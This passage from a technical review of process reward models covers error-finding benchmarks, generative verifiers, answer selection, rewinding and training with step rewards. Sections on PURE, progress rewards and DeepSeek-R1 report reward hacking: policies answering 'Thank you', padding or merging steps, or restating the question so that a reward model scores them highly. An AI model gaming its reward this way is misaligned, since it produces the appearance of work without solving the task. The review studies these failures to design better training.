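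Language models often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems contain an error, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A test that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize a PRM for approving such a solution, and may penalize a stricter PRM for rejecting it. Most PRMs approved these flawed solutions. When a right-answer solution had a faulty step, the original Math-Shepherd PRM located it 13.9% of the time, and the PRM trained on PRM800K located it 38.2% of the time.

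Some PRMs had also drifted towards judging only the answer. In four of those that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. The team's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model (ORM) picked right answers almost as often as their PRM of the same size (68.9% against 69.3%). But when they used the ORM to score each partial solution, its ProcessBench F1 was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

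Song and colleagues also found almost no correlation between seven PRMs' scores on PRMBench and their success at picking answers. But all seven picked answers about equally well, so their ranking at picking answers could easily be due to chance.

To fix this, the Qwen team kept a solution only when the sampled labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team also tried requiring more than one of eight continuations to succeed before counting a step as correct. The PRMs got worse as the requirement rose, presumably because a stricter rule marks too many correct steps as wrong on hard problems.

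### Verifiers that write out their checks

The PRMs in the table score each step of a solution using a small classifier on top of the language model, which takes the model's internal state at the end of the step as input. This is quick but gives no reason for the score. A generative verifier instead writes a check before its verdict, for example "the price after the discount is 60, so the tax should be 10% of 60; step 3 is incorrect". This could help an editor correct the step more than a score of 0.22 would.

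Any language model can try to find the faulty step when prompted to act as a judge, but the results are erratic. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few words of the prompt could move the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Some models ignored the solution and solved the problem themselves, or got stuck in loops until they ran out of tokens.

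Their verifier, ThinkPRM, comes from a short course of extra training:

1. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, writes checks of solutions from PRM800K.
2. A program keeps a check only if it is in the right format, isn't too long, and agrees with the human label on every step.
3. The team fine-tunes a reasoning model on 1,000 of the surviving checks, which cover about 8,000 step labels.

ThinkPRM beat a number-output PRM trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels by up to 8 F1 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. ThinkPRM could also use extra computation to check its work again, and when told to do so on 200 Omni-MATH problems, it led by 15 points.

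This approach does need fewer labels, but most of the skill came from reasoning models that other companies had already trained. Verifiers that write out their checks also don't always outperform those that output a number. In a later comparison across all four parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 59.1, while the Qwen team's number-output PRM, half its size, scored 73.5. The Qwen PRM had far more training data, from a different source.

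Khalifa and colleagues report some weaknesses in ThinkPRM that would affect an editing model. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor measure of its uncertainty. After marking one step wrong, it is more likely to mark the following steps wrong too. Writing a check for every step also takes much more computation than producing only a score.

*R-PRM* (2025), which also builds a PRM around reasoning, calls the limited quality and quantity of step-level data an unsolved problem.

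### Training on the verdict alone

TIPS, a method from September 2026, trains a verifier on data without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train the verifier to write a check, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it isn't, and the step labels aren't rewarded directly. The idea is that a verifier that checks the steps properly will get more verdicts right, so training will reinforce careful checking.

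Training on 3,200 solutions marked only as right or wrong worked surprisingly well, raising the ProcessBench F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2. The table compares this with other results that Fan and colleagues report.

| Verifier | Step-level training signal | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | human labels | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | written checks that match human labels | 59.1 |
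| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | sampled and judge labels | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | none | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4B reasoning model | none | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted | none | 87.9 |

A model from 2024 got the best score in a September 2026 comparison. The comparison included only two newer commercial models, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, so a wider test might well find a higher score.

The written check seems to be essential. When Fan and colleagues had a similar model output its labels with no reasoning first, training raised its F1 by 0.7 points. With reasoning, the gain was 13.9. They also give a theoretical argument for the effect:

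$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) \;-\; H_b(P_e) \;-\; H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the written check *Z* provides about the true step labels *Y*, beyond what the model's internal state *R* contained before it began to write. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the true outcome *D* at that point. The second is the uncertainty implied by the verdict's error rate *P<sub>e</sub>*, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once all the step labels are known. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin flip (1 bit), the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain once the step labels are known. The check must then add at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

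The bound guarantees that the check contains information somewhere, but not that the step labels at its end are correct. A model can also find a shortcut. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell. A version of the model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 kept its gains.

An earlier result suggests the opposite. When Khalifa and colleagues selected ThinkPRM's training checks by their final verdict alone, they got a clearly worse verifier, even with almost twice as many examples. Their test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and imitation instead of reinforcement learning, either of which could explain why the results differ. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, also from September 2026, still treats step annotations as particularly important for finding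 errors, because a Qwen PRM with large-scale step labels came first in its comparison. The TIPS result makes that harder to defend as a general rule, but another team needs to replicate it.

TIPS gives another example of how little answer-picking accuracy changes when a verifier improves. The reasoning model's F1 rose by 25 points, but its accuracy at choosing among eight answers rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

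### With the right solution in view

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether language models can easily find an error when they have a correct solution to compare against. The test used 1,002 wrong attempts at grade-school problems and 2,077 faulty solutions from PRM800K. Every solution contained an error, so the models only had to locate it.

On the PRM800K solutions, GPT-4o correctly identified the faulty step 39.3% of the time without a reference solution and 43.7% with one. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 24.1% to 39.5%. A reference solution may take a different route from the draft, which makes their steps hard to match. In the coat example, the reference might be the single line 80 × 0.75 × 1.1 = 66, with no separate step to compare with the draft's step 3.

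The team therefore added an intermediate stage, in which the model used the reference to write a corrected version of the draft that kept the draft's method. Given this version, GPT-4o reached 49.4% and Llama 47.9%. The result is curious as a case of editing, because the model made the repair first and then used it to find the error.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse on both datasets with the extra stage than with the reference alone. It often copied the original error into its correction and then invented later steps to reach the reference answer, even though it could solve the faulty step correctly on its own. Across models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to locate an error in a solution to it.

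The models in this study date from 2024, and "cannot" is now too strong. On the four parts of ProcessBench, o1-mini located between 74.8% and 88.9% of first errors without a reference. This is only a rough comparison, because the solutions in ProcessBench differ from those in the study.

### The drafts an editor would actually get

F1 gives faulty and sound solutions equal weight, but a good policy's drafts are mostly sound. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates the first error in 55.2% of faulty solutions and passes 83.0% of sound ones. If a policy wrote 100 drafts at this level and 20 were faulty, the PRM would locate the first error in about 11 of those and raise false alarms on about 14 of the sound drafts. An editor that acted on every flag would have more chances to break a sound draft than to fix a faulty step.

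Longer solutions give a verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, and the sound Omni-MATH ones average 7.4. If false alarms were independent and equally likely at each step, the PRM that passes 83.0% of those would raise one on about 2.5% of steps. At that rate, it would pass only 28% of sound solutions with 50 steps. False alarms surely aren't fully independent, but a verifier for long reasoning still needs a much lower error rate per step than the rates measured on these benchmarks.

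Long reasoning also contains attempts that the policy abandons. A wrong step in an abandoned attempt is a real error, but it may not need fixing, and the same is true of a slip that the policy corrects two lines later. If the policy had retracted the tax step in the coat draft and reached 66, the correct answer under a literal reading of the ProcessBench task would still be step 3. The first error that no later step corrects would be more useful to an editor, but a label that gives only the position of the first error doesn't record it. ThinkPRM tends to mark the steps after an error as wrong, so it could also flag the correction.

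Proofs are also hard to verify, because sampled labels and TIPS both depend on knowing whether a solution's final answer is correct, and a proof has no short answer to check. A proof can also fail by leaving out a justification, even if every line is true. DeepSeek trained a separate proof verifier for its DeepSeekMath-V2 model.

There is less evidence outside mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists the benchmarks BIG-Bench Mistake, for logical reasoning, and MR-Ben, for seven fields including medicine, biology and code. ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it outperformed the number-output PRM at picking answers by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on coding problems. The physics test had only 86 questions, and how well a model picks answers is a poor guide to how well it finds errors.

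Fan and colleagues measured error finding directly for software agents that use tools over many turns. TIPS raised the reasoning model's accuracy at locating the first error from 43.7% to 49.1%, a much smaller gain than in mathematics. They attribute the smaller gain to failures that may leave no clearly wrong step in the transcript, such as when an agent never takes a necessary action or gathers too little evidence.

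## What do step scores add when the policy itself is left unchanged?

A verifier that often misplaces the error can still improve answers, because a program around the policy can act on the verifier's scores. The program might sample many drafts and keep the one with the highest score, cut a draft back to its last sound step, or warn the policy partway through a task. The policy's weights stay the same, so the policy is no better at the next problem. These methods also make the policy generate more text, and more tries usually improve its results even without a verifier. A fair test therefore gives the policy the same number of tries with and without the step scores.

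### Choosing among finished drafts

In best-of-N selection, the program returns the highest-scoring of N drafts, and nobody edits anything. A PRM gives each draft several scores, so the program has to combine them. It can multiply the step scores, take the lowest, or use only the last. Suppose the policy writes three drafts for the coat problem, with the winner under each rule in bold:

| Draft | Answer | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
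|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 0.90 on each of six steps | 0.53 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| B | 66 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.75, 0.85 | **0.61** | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C | 68 | 0.96, 0.93, 0.22, 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.22 | **0.97** |

The product treats each score as the probability that a step is correct, so it estimates the chance that every step is correct. It penalizes draft A for having six steps. The minimum doesn't penalize length in this way, but one unfairly low score can give a good draft a low rating. The last-step rule picks the wrong answer here because this PRM scored the final addition on its own, and 60 + 8 = 68 is correct. That rule makes more sense for a PRM trained on the labels of Uesato and colleagues, which count a step as correct only if every step before it is also correct.

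The choice of rule may matter less in practice than in this example. When Lightman and colleagues had their PRM choose among 1,860 solutions per problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

The program can also hold a vote. A plain majority vote returns the most common answer and needs no verifier, which makes it a good baseline for any PRM that chooses from the same N drafts. A weighted vote adds up the scores *s* of the drafts *y<sub>i</sub>* that reach each answer *f*:

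$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_{i:\ \text{answer}(y_i) = f} s(y_i)$$

Adding the last-step scores in the table gives 66 a total of 0.90 + 0.85 = 1.75 and 68 a total of 0.97. The right answer, 66, wins even though draft C, which answered 68, has the highest single score.

### Process against outcome in 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early comparison of the two kinds of reward model. Their 70-billion-parameter policy, fine-tuned on human-written solutions, generated 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, separately from reasoning error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer but at least one wrong step. Human markers judged the steps.

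| How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, most probable token each time | 41.1% | not reported |
| Majority vote over 96 | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM-weighted vote over 96 | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM-weighted vote over 96 | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Voting alone removed almost half of the final-answer errors. Both reward models improved on the vote using the same 96 solutions, and they cut reasoning error by more than half. The difference between the ORM and the PRM is too small to mean much. The PRM's reasoning error ranged from 0.5% to 6.5%, and the ORM's from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on whether both markers or only one had to object to a step. The two models were also similar, because the PRM started as a copy of the ORM and was then trained on only 1,560 hand-marked solutions.

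The system also used the scores to decide when not to answer. When it skipped the 30% of problems whose chosen solutions scored lowest, final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Also training the policy on reward-model scores reduced the error over all problems to 12.7% at best, so most of the improvement came from sampling and selection.

Lightman and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for step labels on the harder MATH problems. Their PRM beat both the ORM and the majority vote at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. They also tested the reward models on 234 questions from exams published after they had compiled the policy's pretraining data, with 100 solutions per question:

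| Exam | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (math competitions) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All questions | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the competition problems. Voting does badly on problems that the policy rarely solves, because the right answer is seldom the most common one. In one hand-picked example, the policy solved a trigonometry problem about once in a thousand tries, and the PRM still ranked a correct solution first out of 1,860. More drafts also give a reward model more chances to make a mistake. On the easiest MATH problems, larger batches contained wrong solutions that the ORM scored above correct ones, so its accuracy fell slightly as N grew,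 while the PRM's did not.

This comparison wasn't controlled, however. The ORM had trained on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and on a different mix. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human markers. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of supervision:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error;
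- one label per solution from the large PRM, which passed a solution only if it passed every step;
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

Each small model then chose among 500 solutions per problem. The models trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM did noticeably better than those trained on answer checking, because the large PRM can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

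Lightman and colleagues say it isn't clear which whole-solution condition is the proper baseline for outcome supervision. They prefer the one that uses the large PRM's labels, because they think MATH overstates the problem of right answers reached by wrong reasoning, but they leave the choice to readers. The PRM's labels make the comparison stricter, because the same model produces both the step labels and the whole-solution labels. In that comparison, adding the location of the first error was enough to make a better selector.

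"Let's Verify Step by Step" suggests that the 2022 study found little difference between process and outcome supervision because it used too few step labels. In the paper's own experiment, a small amount of process supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

### Strong reasoning models leave less to gain

Newer policies write long solutions and often catch their own mistakes. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a PRM still helps to choose among their answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated batches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 solutions to problems from three competition sets. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest trained PRM in the comparison, then picked the solution with the highest minimum step score from each batch.

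This gives 24 comparisons between the PRM and a majority vote over the same number of solutions. The PRM scored higher in two, both with batches of eight, the vote scored higher in five, and the other 17 were ties. With 64 solutions per problem, the two methods tied on every test for both policies. The tests are small (one problem is worth 3.3 points on each AIME), so the narrow wins are weak evidence for either method, but the results show no sign of the lead that PRMs had in 2023.

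On AIME 2025, at least one of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions was right for 93.3% of the problems, but the PRM and the vote each chose a right answer for only 76.7%. A better verifier could have gained up to 17 points. The PRM may have fallen short partly because the policies were better at finding errors than it was. On ProcessBench, QwQ-32B scored 83.7 and DeepSeek-R1 83.5, while the PRM scored 78.3.

Feng and colleagues therefore had each policy judge its own solutions. This raised QwQ-32B to 80.0% on AIME 2025 with 64 solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 to 83.3%. Self-judging was still poor on the hardest problems. On one, only three of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions were correct, but the model accepted 55, including two of the correct ones. Both policies and the PRM date from early 2025 or before, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from a newer verifier.

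Step scores may help more on tasks that require several tools. In *ToolComp*, Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared reward models on questions that a model answers through a series of tool calls. The benchmark has 485 prompts with human-verified answers and 1,731 step labels. When the PRM and ORM ranked the same attempts, the PRM's top choice was right more often, by 19% when a base model wrote the attempts and 11% when a fine-tuned model did. These results don't show whether either reward model would beat a vote, which the PRM in the reasoning-model study failed to do.

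### Rewinding to the last sound step

Best-of-N discards the good steps of a rejected draft along with the bad one. A program can instead use the PRM during writing to choose each next step from several candidates. When Uesato and colleagues tried this in early experiments, final-answer error was 1 to 2% higher than when they ranked whole solutions.

Rewinding works better in a more recent system, *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The policy writes a solution in chunks, each with a single purpose, such as setting up an equation. After each chunk, a judge model writes a short analysis and a verdict. If the chunk passes, the policy continues. Otherwise, the program deletes the chunk and the policy writes another from the same prefix, up to five attempts.

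They train the judge by reinforcement learning, on labels from sampled continuations. One version of the labels compares the policy's chance of success before and after each chunk. For their 7-billion-parameter model, a chunk counts as good if the chance after it is more than 0.7 times the chance before. In the earlier coat example, the tax slip lowered the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.125, a ratio of 0.17, so this rule marks it as bad even though one continuation recovered. The judge starts from the same model as the policy, so the gains don't come from a larger model's knowledge.

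With this judge, the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 79.0% on 500 MATH problems and from 41.5% to 47.5% on a second set. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with its own judge, went from 44.7% to 51.9% and from 17.6% to 21.8%.

The program does the editing here. The policy's context contains neither the deleted chunk nor the judge's analysis, so the policy can make the same mistake again. Rewinding therefore works best on mistakes that the policy makes only some of the time. If it makes the tax slip in 40% of its draws from step 2, the chance of five slips in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If it has learned the wrong tax rule and slips 95% of the time, the chance is 77%, and rewinding mostly repeats the error.

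Rewinding also uses extra tokens. Counting deleted tokens, the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote about 1.6 times as many as in a single pass, and the smaller policy wrote 2.4 times as many. These figures exclude the judge's own analyses. Xiong and colleagues compare their results with one uninterrupted solution, not with an equal amount of fresh sampling. With 2.4 times the tokens, the smaller policy could have written two complete solutions for the judge to choose between.

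Xiong and colleagues also compared judges. A simpler judge, which gave a verdict without an analysis, raised the larger policy's average over the two test sets from 57.4% to 61.3%, while the full judge raised it to 63.3%. The full judge deleted more text, which they take as evidence that it finds more errors. But the extra deletions also gave the policy more tries, so the comparison doesn't separate better judgment from more sampling. With the smaller policy, the judge that deleted the most text didn't produce the highest accuracy.

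### Advice to software agents

Rewinding is harder when the policy acts on something outside its own text. When a coding agent edits a file, deleting that step from its transcript doesn't undo the edit. A verifier can avoid the problem by checking each action before the agent takes it. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) uses a PRM to score several candidate actions and steer the agent towards the most promising. This takes extra computation, because the agent never takes most of the candidates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the agent needed fewer steps, but the step scores correlated poorly with whether it completed the task.

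SWE-PRM (2025) gives an agent advice while it works, but the agent has to make any change itself. *Wink* (2026) describes SWE-PRM as a PRM that watches for common kinds of waste, such as redundant exploration, loops of repeated tool calls and failure to stop. These warnings concern progress more than correctness.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that SWE-PRM used proprietary models as the PRM and improved the agents' performance. A capable adviser may supply part of the solution along with the warning, so a fair test would also measure how well the adviser does the task alone. It would also give the unadvised agent the same budget for fresh attempts. Neither summary mentions either comparison, so the reported improvement is weak evidence that the step-level advice itself caused it.

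### Checking single steps with a solver

Judges make mistakes, but in some fields a program can check a reasoning step by formal logic. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, do this for proofs about computer programs. Their system, LORIS, looks for loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop runs. For a loop that repeats the code *S* while condition *B* holds, an invariant *I* must satisfy

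$$P \Rightarrow I, \qquad \{I \land B\}\; S\; \{I\}, \qquad (I \land \lnot B) \Rightarrow Q$$

A loop invariant must follow from the starting conditions *P*, remain true after each pass through the loop, and imply the desired result *Q* when the loop ends. An existing verification tool checks these conditions, but its verdict doesn't show where the model's reasoning went wrong.

In one example, a counter *j* runs from 1 to *m*, and each pass adds 1 to a variable *a* or subtracts 1 from it. The task is to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. The model proposed a correct bound on *a* in terms of *j* but left out the fact that *j* never exceeds *m* + 1. LORIS then proceeded as follows:

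1. It asked the model to prove, step by step, that its invariants gave the desired result. The model wrote that *j* = *m* + 1 when the loop ends.
2. A separate session of the model translated this step into a logical claim, (*j* > *m*) ⇒ (*j* = *m* + 1).
3. A solver, a program that tests whether such claims always hold, rejected the claim.
4. LORIS told the model which step had failed and why, and the model added the missing bound.

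When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced a correct invariant with one that couldn't be proved. This is a single example, but it shows a policy using a step-level verdict to repair its own work without changing its weights.

The team tested LORIS on 460 programs, with five runs on each. Using GPT-4.1, it solved 445 of them at least once, against 414 and 409 for two rival systems that gave the same model less detailed feedback. On 50 harder programs, it solved 45, against 25 and 42. All three systems had the same limits of 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens per run, but LORIS used more of its allowance. On the 460 programs, its successful runs averaged about 11,000 tokens, four times the average for the rival that used fewer tokens.

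The results also allow a rough comparison with fresh attempts, because each of the five runs per program began with an attempt made without feedback. With GPT-4.1, at least one of these five attempts was right for 305 programs. LORIS solved another 140 on which all five had failed. That is a large gain, but the feedback runs also gave the model more tries. A stricter test would use the same number of tokens on fresh attempts and stop when one passed the verification tool.

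Even solver-checked feedback can be wrong, because a language model translates the steps. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found that 90 were accurate. Correct feedback didn't always lead to a repair either. In one failed case, the proof depended on noticing that the program could never reach a certain branch, so a variable could never become negative. The feedback pointed to errors in the model's reasoning about negative values, and the model kept trying to fix that reasoning instead of dropping it.

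## What does a policy learn when step scores are its reward?

Unlike selection or rewinding, training with step scores as rewards may improve the policy's work on later problems, even without a verifier. Training is also a harder test for a PRM. When a PRM picks among 64 drafts, its scoring errors matter only if they affect one of those drafts. Over hundreds of training updates, the policy moves towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including steps it scores highly by mistake.

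### Which tokens a step score changes

The standard policy-gradient update gives each token its own weight:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here *A<sub>t</sub>* is the advantage of the token *y<sub>t</sub>*. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of *G* rollouts for each problem and computes

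$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

This is the advantage from the coat example divided by the spread of the rewards, though some versions skip the division. Every token in rollout *i* gets the same advantage.

If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, all *G* rewards in a group are equal with probability *p<sup>G</sup>* + (1 − *p*)<sup>*G*</sup>, and the group then provides no signal. At *p* = 0.05 and *G* = 8, this happens about two-thirds of the time. *VeriGate* adds that such a group may still change the weights, because GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On hard problems, this penalty can undo some of what the policy has learned. One pass of GRPO over a hard problem set reduced the share of problems with no successful rollout only from 79.2% to 77.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

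A PRM can give each step its own advantage, but the result depends on how the algorithm passes credit between steps. In most reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so the tokens of step *k* receive *r<sub>k</sub>* + *r<sub>k+1</sub>* + … up to the last step, and the score of step 3 affects steps 1, 2 and 3. An algorithm can also credit each step with its own score alone. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest score from a step onwards, and gives no credit to the steps after the worst one.

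Suppose a PRM scores steps from −1 to 1 and judges each line of the coat draft separately, so that the addition in step 4 gets a high score. Before any baseline is subtracted, the credits are:

| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Minimum | Own score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 25% of 80 is 20 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2. 80 − 20 = 60 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3. Tax is 10% of 80 | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
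| 4. The price is 68 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The sum gives the faulty tax step positive credit, because the score of the step after it outweighs the penalty.

### Why adding up the scores goes wrong

Summing the step scores also favours long solutions. Eight steps at 0.8 total 6.4, while four steps at 0.9 total only 3.6, so the long solution gets more reward even though each of its steps scores lower. A policy could therefore raise its reward by splitting steps or adding filler. If the reward is the minimum step score instead, the long solution gets 0.8 and the short one gets 0.9, so the short one gets the higher reward.

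Cheng and colleagues call their minimum-based method PURE. It multiplies each step score by a weight before training:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Low scores get large weights. At *T* = 0.1, the value they used, nearly all the weight in the coat draft falls on step 3, so the transformed scores are about 0, 0, −0.6 and 0. Summing them as usual then gives the values in the table's minimum column, and the rest of the training code can stay the same.

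Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step scores, training of the math-specialised 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average over five math benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. The PRM gave high scores to opening steps that discussed how to approach the problem and lower scores to the steps that did the work, so the policy learned to discuss the problem and never solve it. This, rather than length, caused the collapse. Cheng and colleagues argue that summed rewards also grow with the number of steps, but they didn't run a test that isolates length.

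With the minimum, PRM scores alone brought this model to an average of 49.3, about the same as training on final answers (48.3). On one benchmark, PRM-based training reached the same accuracy as final-answer training with about 30% as many updates. A mixture that used PRM scores on all the problems and an answer check on a tenth of them did best, at 53.3. Much of that lead comes from a single competition set, on which the mixture scored 82.5% and each pure method 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three averages are within a point of each other. The two other Qwen models gained 2.0 and 2.7 points from the mixture over the better pure method, so the mixture probably helps, but by less than the 4.0-point lead on this model.

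These scores come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so they don't reflect what happened later. At update 270, the policy trained only on PRM scores began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. PRM rewards rose while accuracy fell sharply. This kind of PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so it finds no error in "Thank you" and can't detect that the solution ends there. The same failure occurred in every run that used only PRM rewards, so taking the minimum delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

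Cheng and colleagues describe two further failures. With an unsuitable baseline, the policy put its whole solution into one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. In another run, which combined PRM scores with an answer check, the policy began producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These passed the answer check, and the PRM didn't give them low scores because its training data contained nothing similar. Training collapsed within five updates.

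### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, change what the score measures. They reward a step for the change it makes to the probability of success:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

Here *s<sub>h</sub>* is the prefix before step *h*, *a<sub>h</sub>* is the step, and *Q<sup>μ</sup>* is the probability that a policy μ reaches the right answer after that step. In the coat draft, suppose this probability is 0.5 before anything is written and 0.6, 0.75 and 0.125 after steps 1, 2 and 3. The first two steps receive rewards of +0.10 and +0.15, and step 3, which contains the tax error, receives −0.625. Step 4 gives 68 as the answer, which lowers the probability to zero, so it receives −0.125.

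These changes add up to −0.5, the final probability minus the initial one. The intermediate probabilities cancel in a solution of any length, so padding that doesn't affect the chance of success adds no reward.

Setlur and colleagues add progress to the outcome reward. The weight on each step becomes

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$$

where π is the policy in training and α sets the strength of the progress term. In the earlier group of four tries, the failed coat draft had an advantage of −0.25 on every token. With α = 1 and the progress values above, steps 1 to 3 would get −0.15, −0.10 and −0.875. With α = 2, step 2 would get +0.05, so training would encourage a sound step from a failed draft.

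The policy μ, called the prover, has to be different from π. If μ = π, the progress term is *Q<sup>π</sup>* minus the value of the prefix. That value is the same whatever step comes next, so on average it has no effect on the update. This leaves (1 + α) *Q<sup>π</sup>*, which gives the outcome update with a larger step size. A policy's own progress therefore adds no information beyond the outcomes, at least when the values are exact.

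The prover also can't be too strong or too weak. One way to make it stronger is to let the policy make *K* attempts and count a success if any of them works, which turns a success probability *q* into 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>. The tax slip lowers *q* from 0.75 to 0.125. With four attempts, the success probability still drops sharply, from 0.996 to 0.41. With 32 attempts, it only drops from 1.00 to 0.99, because a prover that strong nearly always recovers from the error. On a hard problem, extra attempts make an error easier to detect. If an error lowers *q* from 0.02 to 0.002, the drop is 0.018 with one attempt and about 0.07 with four.

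According to the paper's theoretical analysis, a good prover separates the policy's good steps from its bad ones and doesn't rank them very differently from how the policy would. It can be weaker than the policy. In the experiments, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was the best prover for both the 2- and the 9-billion-parameter policies, even though both policies outperformed it within a few updates.

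Setlur and colleagues write that automatically labelled PRMs had previously improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%. Training with progress rewards beat outcome-reward training by more than 7% in accuracy, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. This saving doesn't account for the compute used to generate rollouts for training the progress verifier. The trained policies were also more likely to produce a correct answer within any given number of tries up to 128, which suggests they explored a wider range of solutions.

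The team also tried using a strong prover's success probability as the reward, instead of the change in that probability. The policy learned to only rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve a restated problem, so every restatement earned a high score.

### PRIME, and DeepSeek's decision to leave PRMs out

A fixed PRM gets less reliable as the policy's solutions diverge from those the PRM was trained on. PRIME, a method from 2025, keeps updating the PRM as the policy trains. It uses an implicit reward, the log-ratio of a trained model's probabilities to a reference model's, and learning this reward requires only final-answer labels. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, PRIME derives its step rewards from those labels and the policy's own rollouts, so every batch provides data for improving the PRM.

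Cheng and colleagues compared a PRIME model with two models that started from the same base and were trained on final answers, one public and one their own. The PRIME model averaged 48.9 over the five benchmarks, the public model 48.0, and their own 48.3. The three training recipes differed, so gaps of less than a point are weak evidence for or against the step rewards. Cheng and colleagues also point out that PRIME still depends heavily on an answer check, so it doesn't test whether a PRM can train a policy without one.

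The 2025 DeepSeek-R1 report lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts. According to the report, a step is hard to define in general reasoning, and whether an intermediate step is right is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. The team also expected any learned PRM to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more compute and complicates the pipeline. They thought PRMs were useful for reranking answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

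The failures in PURE support the point about reward hacking. To counter reward hacking, several methods from 2026 limit how much a learned score can affect training.

### Using the PRM only when every rollout fails

VeriGate relies on the answer check wherever it can. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, the PRM scores the steps, and each step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, compared with the average for the group. If every answer is right, the PRM is not used.

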